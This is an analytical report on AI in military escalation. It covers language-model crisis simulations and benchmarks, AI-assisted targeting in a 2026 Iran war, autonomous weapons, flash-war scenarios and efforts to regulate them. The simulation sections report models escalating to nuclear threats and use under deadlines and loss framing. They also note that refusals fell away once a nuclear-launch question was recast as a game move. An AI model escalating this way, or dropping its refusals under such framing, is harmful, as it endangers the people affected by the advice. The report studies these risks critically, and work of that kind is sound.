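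The scenarios also differed between the two groups of games. The open-ended games were about an alliance under test or a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline games were about a race for minerals, a military standoff, the survival of a regime and the fear of a first strike. In the first-strike scenario, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the regime scenario they were told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of the rest of the scenario.

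The mineral race provides the clearest evidence of the deadline's effect, because its prompt mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. GPT-5.2 reached escalation levels of 450 and 725 in that scenario, at or above its highest level in any open-ended game. It escalated further in most of the other deadline games, which had more alarming prompts, so the deadline and the wording probably both mattered.

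Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline. He quotes the model from turn 40 of a mineral race that should have ended at turn 15. These games support his interpretation, but he gives no separate figures for them. A proper test would run each scenario with and without a final turn. Studying decision time would require changing something else, such as how much a model can write before choosing or whether it receives a second sensor report.

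Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected. The tournament is better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on its situation than it is of how any current model would behave.

### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put a single model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 options ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The prompt described actions as having real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

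Rivera and colleagues tested five models available in 2023. All five showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even in a scenario that began without conflict. The simulated countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their prompts probably affected the results, and they had no human players for comparison.

*Human vs. Machine* compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis. The study began with 107 experts and grew to 214, in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the next move, the weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams facing the same choices.

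GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models recommended "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts. This rule is stricter than the anticipatory self-defence that the US Navy allowed its captains in the 1980s. Despite this caution about shooting first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose to use the new weapon for automated targeting more often than the experts did.

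The simulated teams were poor imitations of people. Their discussions had a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. The low priority given to avoiding escalation may explain the increase.

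### Calmer results

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game to see whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

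Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that a few dozen words can make a large difference, but a user who wants bolder options could use the same sensitivity to push the model toward escalation. Escalation scores still rose during the 14 days in every version they tracked over time. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a model that always surrendered would have scored well too.

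Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, had earlier called Rivera and colleagues' warning "overly simplistic". He had five models choose whether to negotiate, match the opponent's move or escalate in separate decisions about a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a blocked trade route. In English, they chose to escalate in one of more than 700 decisions. In a French version of the border dispute, they chose to escalate in 12 of about 245.

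The models took more risk when the prompt described a loss instead of an opportunity. In the border dispute, they matched the opponent's move in 75 per cent of decisions under the loss wording and 32 per cent under the gain wording. People show the same tendency, which prospect theory describes. This tendency may also help explain GPT-5.2's behaviour when it faced defeat near a deadline.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested models on 151 written scenarios with no opponent and no turns. Of these, 76 were about escalation, and the study varied the country making the decision. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers about escalation, and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

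### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model had to do | How often it chose the most severe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Run a country among eight for 14 days | Nuclear attacks in rare cases |
| Elbaum and Panter | The same game, with a small model | One nuclear attack in about 400 actions before any changes |
| Payne, 2025 | Make one choice from three options | Escalated once in over 700 decisions in English |
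| Payne, 2026 | Win a crisis against another model | Reached 450 or higher in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Make one recommendation from five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The last two rows differ partly because one study counts games and the other counts single answers. The average tournament game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If models used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of decisions, independently each time, a game of that length would have a 47 per cent chance of including at least one use.

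Payne's 95 per cent also seems to include threats at 850 and 950, since it covers everything from 450 upwards. His figures list 28 such actions that an opponent had a chance to answer, and at most 42 more could have come on final turns, which makes between 4 and 11 per cent of about 658 decisions. Nuclear steps were still more common in the tournament than in the benchmark. At least 41 per cent of decisions involved one, even if it was only an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

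Some models appear in more than one study, so differences between the models cannot explain the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never escalated in Payne's 2025 experiment, but it reached 450 or higher in 86 per cent of its results in the tournament. The 2025 experiment rewarded negotiating, which guaranteed a small gain, while escalating had a 75 per cent chance of achieving nothing. In the tournament, the side that escalated further gained territory.

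GPT-5.2 appears in both the tournament and the benchmark. In the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some prompts saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These sentences increased the share of GPT-5.2's answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons by only 4.2 percentage points. This suggests that alarming wording alone did not cause the change in its behavior in the tournament, though Payne's wording was stronger and his game also had a winner.

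Escalation also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played the alliance scenario against itself for 40 turns, neither side went beyond a nuclear warning at 125, but the same scenario reached 575 when it played against Claude. Tests that ask a model a single question can't measure this effect because they include no opponent.

Framing a decision as a game also changes how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching nuclear weapons. All nine models in that study took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins. A high rate of nuclear use under these rules may mean that a model understood the game, not that it would give a government the same advice.

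### What this means for advice from models

The benchmark is closest to how a staff officer might use a model, and its most worrying result for that purpose is inconsistency. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing that at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could keep asking until the model recommends one.

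Consistent advice can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

Which country the models advised affected their answers more than the added sentences about survival did. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. But a planning staff would see more nuclear threats if it used a model to play North Korea than if it used one to play the United States, even in the same crisis.

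The benchmark offered no option to consult allies or ask for more information, and no human experts answered the same questions. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which, according to Rivera and colleagues, is developing decision systems for the US government.

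None of these simulations includes a person who receives the advice and decides whether to follow it. Rivera and colleagues warn that an overloaded leader might approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the decisions to the model. The cadets who followed software's wrong advice about aircraft show that people do defer to it, but identifying a wing shape is much simpler than judging whether to threaten a war.

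### Weapons that do not use language models

The software in a Patriot battery or the Phalanx gun tracks an object, compares measurements such as speed and course with set criteria, and classifies the object or fires. It does not process a description of a crisis or take its country's reputation into account. The Tornado's crew died because a computer misclassified their aircraft as a missile, and testing a chatbot's views on nuclear strategy would not have revealed that fault. Engineers can look for such errors by feeding the weapon recorded or simulated radar tracks, including those of friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment.

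Language-model games also leave out speed. Both players in the tournament submitted their moves and then waited for the result, no matter how long each reply took to generate. In a flash war, one system would react before the people on the other side had understood the previous move. Simulating that would require real reaction times, sensor errors and firing rules for both sides, and the players would not need to use language.

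## AI-assisted and autonomous military response

A warship's crew can use software to recommend a target, to fire unless someone objects, or to fire without asking, within limits that someone set earlier. All three modes can use the same radar and missiles, but they differ in who is in charge and how long those people have to decide.

With a decision-support system, a captain facing an unidentified aircraft still orders every shot, but the software's settings determine which contacts the captain looks at. If the software tracks 200 contacts and displays ten as threats, the captain decides how to respond to those ten, but the engineers who chose the criteria have in effect already decided that the other 190 are not threats.

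Supervised defence, in which the captain is "on the loop", is meant for attacks that arrive too fast for the captain to approve each shot. Once the crew switches the system on, it fires at anything that meets its criteria. The captain's authority over each shot is then limited to vetoing it between the alarm and the launch.

In an autonomous response, nobody reviews individual shots. Whoever activated the system authorised them, perhaps months in advance and without knowing what the targets would be.

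| Arrangement | Who authorises a shot | When | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | A person who has seen the software's output | Just before the shot | Analysis takes less time, which people can spend on checking or on attacking more targets |
| Supervised defence | The person who switched the system on, while another can veto | Before the attack | People have seconds in which to object |
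| Autonomous response | The person who set the limits and activated the system | Minutes to months before | Nobody has to decide during the attack, and nobody gets the chance |

A weapon's classification can change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are technically capable of full autonomy and that only policy keeps them semi-autonomous. A government could change that policy during a crisis, and its opponent might not find out until the weapons fired.

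Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, make a similar distinction for the decision to go to war. Software may advise leaders who are considering war, or an automated defence may start a war that no leader chose, for instance if two navies' unmanned submarines clash or a system responds to a cyberattack by itself. Erskine and Miller regard more direct use of AI in such decisions as inevitable. Their evidence is mostly indirect, such as the use of AI in gathering intelligence and reported trials of software that predicts enemy attacks.

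### Activation as predelegation

Switching on an autonomous response system is a form of predelegation. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *weapons autonomy*, covers any that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. As with Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, a person grants authority in advance, states the conditions for using it, and may be out of reach when those conditions arise. An enemy therefore cannot prevent the response by cutting the link to headquarters. Eisenhower delegated to a few senior commanders, but the officer who activates an autonomous weapon may be quite junior, in which case leaders may have delegated first to that officer and then to the machine.

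Officers who hold identical orders can still disagree, which gives a fleet some protection against mistakes. The captains of the Vincennes and the frigate Sides tracked the same airliner in 1988, and only one of them saw a threat. Two copies of the same software would have given the same answer if they had received the same data. A faulty update could also spread an error to every unit on the same day. Engineers can correct software everywhere at once, which no navy can do with its captains' judgement, but they would have to find the fault before the crisis ended.

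People also notice when an order no longer fits. In 1962, General Norstad did not put NATO's forces on a higher alert because he thought doing so would cause harm. A machine that compares speed and course with fixed criteria cannot judge whether those criteria still serve the president's purpose. Engineers can build in some substitutes for this judgment. US policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish an engagement within the period and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or seek further instructions. Such a rule works for changes the designers foresaw, such as a target leaving the area, but not for a ceasefire that nobody has entered into the system.

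Machine learning makes errors in automated weapons harder to explain and predict. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, explains that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and its performance can fall sharply in conditions unlike them. Unlike an officer posted to an unfamiliar country, it may not detect that conditions have changed. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on landscapes in Russia or Germany and might give wrong answers with full confidence.

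Human commanders are not always preferable to automated systems. The Kwantung Army's officers used their freedom of action to drag Japan into Manchuria in 1931, whereas a missile battery running on fixed rules cannot pursue aims of its own. Governments that automate such a defensive weapon reduce the risk of disobedience but increase the risk that the weapon will follow its rules in a situation where it should not.

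### AI targeting in the Iran war

US forces used AI decision support on a large scale against Iran in 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data in seconds (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated the main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system identifies possible targets and queues them for commanders to consider.

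Accounts of what the software did in combat come largely from anonymous sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals, then recommends weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ranked targets within Maven and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Citing the Washington Post, Military Times adds that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

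A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the campaign's pace doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target. Twenty teams working in parallel could have spent almost half an hour on each one, and planners may have examined many of the targets before the war began.

On that first day a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had used old intelligence that did not show the school. Former military officials blamed people, not AI, because people had given Maven the outdated data. By late March the Pentagon had given no official explanation.

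If that account is right, better image recognition might not have saved the school. Someone needed to check the coordinates against recent evidence, such as the school's website. The strike is still relevant to decision support because software can turn an old database error into a missile strike more quickly, with fewer people handling the file. A commander who approves a target from a queue has formal authority over the strike but may know only what the queue displays.

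Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI. At a congressional hearing on 16 September, critics disputed that a person's approval is enough. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that software had cut hours of work to minutes, so a person could approve a strike without controlling the decision.

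Both Hegseth and his critics may be describing the same procedure accurately. Judging it would require evidence such as how long reviewers spent on each target, what they consulted besides the software, and how often they rejected its recommendation. A rejection rate near zero would suggest that they were approving without checking, unless the software was almost always right. Maven apparently is not that accurate, since Military Times reports from Pentagon data that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. That rate is poor for a system that fires, but may be acceptable for one that tells analysts where to look, if they have time to check.

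American doctrine may be moving away from this division of labour. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting manual in April without announcing it, and that Bloomberg journalists later read the text. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy, though it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The chapter is evidence of planners' expectations and does not establish what American forces were doing in 2026.

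### Other systems in service

Automated missile defence is the best-established case of machines firing without a human order for each shot. ARI lists the Phalanx gun, Aegis and Patriot, along with the Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a target. All have existed for decades and can choose and attack targets this way under defined conditions. A crew can leave the automatic mode off, so a ship's equipment alone does not show whether a person decided to fire in a particular battle.

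Russian officials have described a battlefield management system called Svod, which is supposed to combine reconnaissance from many sources and help commanders choose what to do. That would make it a decision-support system, like Maven. These are a government's claims about its own equipment, and they cannot establish how well Svod works or how widely Russian units rely on it.

Claims about drones in Ukraine also go further than the evidence supports. Drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, but that figure includes drones steered by pilots. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

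On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply unmanned systems for all the American services. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise it, but according to the memo the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if no legislation passes. In early December the command was still at the planning stage and had no permanent commander.

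| System or use | What is well established | What remains a claim, a plan or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools in the Iran war | American forces used them to sort intelligence | How many targets they proposed, and whether they had any part in the Minab strike |
| Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot | They can fire automatically under set conditions | How often crews use that mode |
| Svod | Russian officials have described it | Its reliability and the extent of its use |
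| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Units use semi-autonomous drones | The share of attacks in which software chose the target |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | The Pentagon has approved its mission | Its legal powers and what it will field |

### The flash-war argument

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* sets out how machines like these might turn a skirmish into a war before anyone could stop them. Its argument depends on four premises:

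- Opposing armed forces both give machines a large part in decisions to use force.
- The machines react to each other's actions.
- Their reactions raise the level of violence.
- People cannot interrupt the exchange in time.

Military responses are only partly automated on both sides. Many navies have automatic defences against missiles, but the American government denies that its AI chooses targets for attack. Iran's dispersed command system, which kept its forces firing in 2026, relied on officers with standing instructions. The Center also counts decision-support software, because a commander with minutes to respond might accept whatever it proposes. Its example is a warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that joins Poland to Lithuania. A flash war of this kind could happen without fully autonomous weapons, but only if people on both sides deferred to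 software almost every time. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft in only about 8 per cent of cases, though they were not facing an incoming missile.

Two automated systems can operate near each other without triggering each other. A Phalanx gun fires at incoming missiles, and nothing it does triggers another ship's Phalanx. A chain reaction requires at least one system that fires back at the attacker and an opposing system that treats this fire as a new attack.

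Suppose side A's autonomous systems fire *a* shots on average for each shot they receive, and side B's fire *b*. Each full exchange multiplies the amount of fire by *a* × *b*, so fire grows only if the product is above 1. If both numbers are 1.5, the product is 2.25, and after five exchanges one shot has grown into a salvo of about 58. If A's government then restricts its own systems to 0.6, the product falls to 0.9 and the exchange dies away. One government can therefore prevent a runaway exchange without its opponent's agreement, but only by leaving some attacks unanswered, which it may be unwilling to do.

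More shots do not necessarily mean a wider war. Launchers run out of missiles, and a programmed limit on targets could stop a clash much as the limits of commanders' authority did in Bouchard's cases. The Center expects worse because it thinks military AI will optimise for the chance of winning, and so may escalate as the best immediate move even when both sides would be better off holding back. That concern is reasonable for software with that objective, but it does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. The language models in crisis simulations also behaved very differently when the rules rewarded different things.

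Whether people could interrupt an automated exchange of missiles depends on the weapons as well as the software. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour needs about 11 minutes to travel 100 miles. If each side's systems fire back only after a missile arrives, ten alternating shots take almost two hours, however fast the computers are. If the systems fire back as soon as they detect a launch, all ten could be launched within a minute or two. If a government automates interception but leaves counterattack to a person, its leaders have most of those 11 minutes to decide whether to strike back.

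The danger is therefore greatest where weapons act almost instantly or forces are very close together, as with cyberattacks, jamming, and drones operating in the same few square miles. It is smaller for long-range missiles, unless governments automate retaliation on warning of an attack. No publicly known clash has met all four conditions. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft, which shows that an automated system can make a lethal mistake within a minute, but no opposing automated system responded.

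### The stock-market crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Supporters of the flash-war argument use this "flash crash" as their main example because automated trading programs drove much of it. The Center describes a fall of more than 9 per cent in five minutes, but that was roughly the Dow Jones index's total loss at its lowest point of the day. The index lost about 600 of those nearly 1,000 points in the five minutes, which is still extraordinary.

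Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, without regard to price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume and caused the program to sell faster. Each program followed instructions that looked sensible, but together they produced a collapse that none of their owners wanted.

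A safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a little longer, and the exchanges later cancelled trades made at the most absurd prices. Regulators then introduced automatic trading halts for single stocks, known as circuit breakers.

The crash is good evidence that automated systems can set off a harmful loop even under common rules and close supervision. It is much weaker evidence that a war would follow the same course, because traders exchange orders in thousandths of a second, while most weapons take much longer to reach their targets. Traders also want the market to keep working, whereas an enemy may want to destroy the other side's forces, and a missile strike, unlike a trade, cannot be cancelled afterwards.

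The trading halt is even harder to copy because, as the Center acknowledges, nobody on a battlefield has an exchange's authority to stop everyone at once. The Center proposes a treaty requiring a circuit breaker in all military AI. If measures such as the number of combatants, the spread of the front and the variety of weapons rose too quickly, the circuit breaker would pause offensive operations on both sides but let surveillance continue.

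Each side would have to trust that the other had installed the breaker in its weapons and had not disabled it. They would also need to agree on the numbers during a battle, while both were jamming sensors and hiding forces. An attacker could destroy its main targets in the first minutes and then benefit from the pause. The Center suggests designing the measures to catch subtler aggression and letting defenders respond proportionately, but exempting defenders would give both governments a reason to call themselves the defender.

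Pauses that one side imposes on itself look more practical. A battery that stops counterattacking reduces the exchange of fire. In the 2010 market crash, by contrast, many trading firms' systems stopped on their own when prices moved sharply, which made the crash worse because the firms that stopped included buyers. A navy could let its systems fire a fixed number of shots before an officer had to renew their authority. It could exempt defence against incoming missiles so that the pause did not leave the ship helpless.

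### Whether faster machines can make a crisis safer

Speed can give leaders more time to decide when the opponent has set the deadline. If a captain has six minutes before an aircraft arrives, and software cuts identification from three minutes to thirty seconds, the captain has two and a half more minutes to make another radio call or check a second sensor.

In an offensive campaign, commanders set the pace themselves, and the evidence from 2026 is that they used the time AI saved to move faster. Cooper praised the tools for allowing decisions "faster than the enemy can react". According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine expects AI to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, and to raise the tempo of operations. The software doesn't require this, and a headquarters could keep the old tempo and check every target twice, but only if someone willing to give up the advantage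 of speed ordered it.

Machines also do not panic, and the Vincennes is the strongest case that this is an advantage. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing while frightened operators reported that it was diving. But machines still depend on accurate data, and software fed by the misaligned radar in the Flight PS752 shootdown would have been as wrong about the airliner's direction as the operator was.

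Some of the best decisions in earlier crises came from people who, like Stanislav Petrov and Captain Herrick, doubted their equipment because of knowledge from outside the sensor readings. An automated system could include a rule to discount a five-missile attack like the one Petrov dismissed, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand. The evidence favours using machines to organise the readings accurately and people to judge whether the readings make sense.

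A missile a few seconds from a ship leaves a government no choice but to automate the response, which is why navies bought automatic guns long before modern AI. The crew of the USS Stark, however, had time to use the ship's defences and did not. Retaliation rarely has to be so fast, provided the forces that would carry it out can survive the first strike.

ARI considers lost communications the strongest argument for autonomy. Jamming can make a drone useless unless it is able to act alone. But jamming also prevents anyone from recalling the drone, so its errors are hardest to stop when autonomy is most valuable. How much this matters for escalation depends on what the drone is allowed to do alone. A designer can let it continue photographing an area without letting it attack ships that enter.

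A government may automate because it believes an opponent is doing so. The American targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason full autonomy may become necessary. If Russian and Chinese planners draw the same conclusion from American statements, each side could adopt faster systems than it would have chosen alone. This resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of attack, except that governments have months or years to discuss it.

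### Rules on authority

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). Weapons must pass realistic tests and be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Cyberattack is one of the most likely places for a flash war, and software that only recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so the directive hardly covers two of the most important military uses of AI.

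President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June 2026 and, according to the Office of Senator Gallego, gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update might shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and Oliverio's report on the hearing two weeks later still treated the 2023 version as current policy.

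Senators have tried to put stronger requirements into law through the annual defence bill. Under a framework approved by a Senate committee, human judgement would mean that operators can supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keeps records of how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. NOTUS found the bill vague about what human judgement would look like when AI helps to plan attacks. Congress had not passed the bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

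The only understanding on military AI that the American and Chinese leaders have reached in person concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections. It rules out giving a machine launch authority, but it still permits a system in which a president has five minutes to accept or reject a machine's warning. Most of the danger in a false alarm comes from this short decision time, which the statement does not address.

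International talks on other autonomous weapons have moved slowly. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). In a UN General Assembly committee, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed negotiations in October. Support is therefore wide, but it does not include some of the armed forces whose weapons matter most.

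### Rules on time and verification

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for operational commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator meant to supervise a weapon will merely approve what it does.

Requiring five seconds would prevent only the most mechanical approvals. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Captain Rogers had more than three. Both also used the kind of defensive system that the exemption would probably cover. The proposal might do more good by making a human decision the default, so that a commander who wanted full autonomy would have to request a waiver, which would leave a record. ARI's companion proposal would require suppliers to document a system's training data and known failures before winning a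 contract. This could have helped the Tornado's crew more, because testers can find in advance that a system's criteria for recognising a missile are too broad.

Verification is difficult because a missile launcher looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. If policy alone keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, as Tan describes, an inspector who examined it in the morning could not vouch for its setting that afternoon. Governments can check their own forces much better than one another's. Logs could show an American inspector how long an American operator took to approve a target, but few governments would give such logs to an enemy. Rivals can more easily observe limits on where weapons operate, how many there are and how far they can reach than limits on software.

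| Limit | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit who decides? | Does it protect time to decide? | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version under revision | Yes, loosely | Sets no minimum | The Pentagon, through tests and reviews |
| Senate defence bill | Not law at last report | Yes | Requires a way to intervene, but no minimum time | Congress, through records and incident reports |
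| ARI's five-second rule | Proposal | Yes, with waivers | Yes, but briefly | American inspectors, through system logs |
| US–China nuclear statement | Political commitment since 2024 | Yes | No | Neither side can inspect the other |
| UN instrument | Two years of talks agreed | Probably | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China AI-incident channel | Announced in September 2026 | No | It could, by speeding up explanations | Each side knows whether a message came, not whether it is true |

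The incident channel is the only measure in the table for communicating after something has gone wrong. The United States announced it, along with a wider dialogue on AI, on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Trump and Xi. The channel could let one government tell the other within minutes that a machine had fired by mistake.

Like the hot line, though, the channel helps only if the sender knows what happened. A government whose drone had sunk a ship would first have to find out which software was running, what it had detected and whether other units had the same fault. Its most useful early message might be that it had switched off every system of that type, because the other side could see whether those systems had stopped firing.
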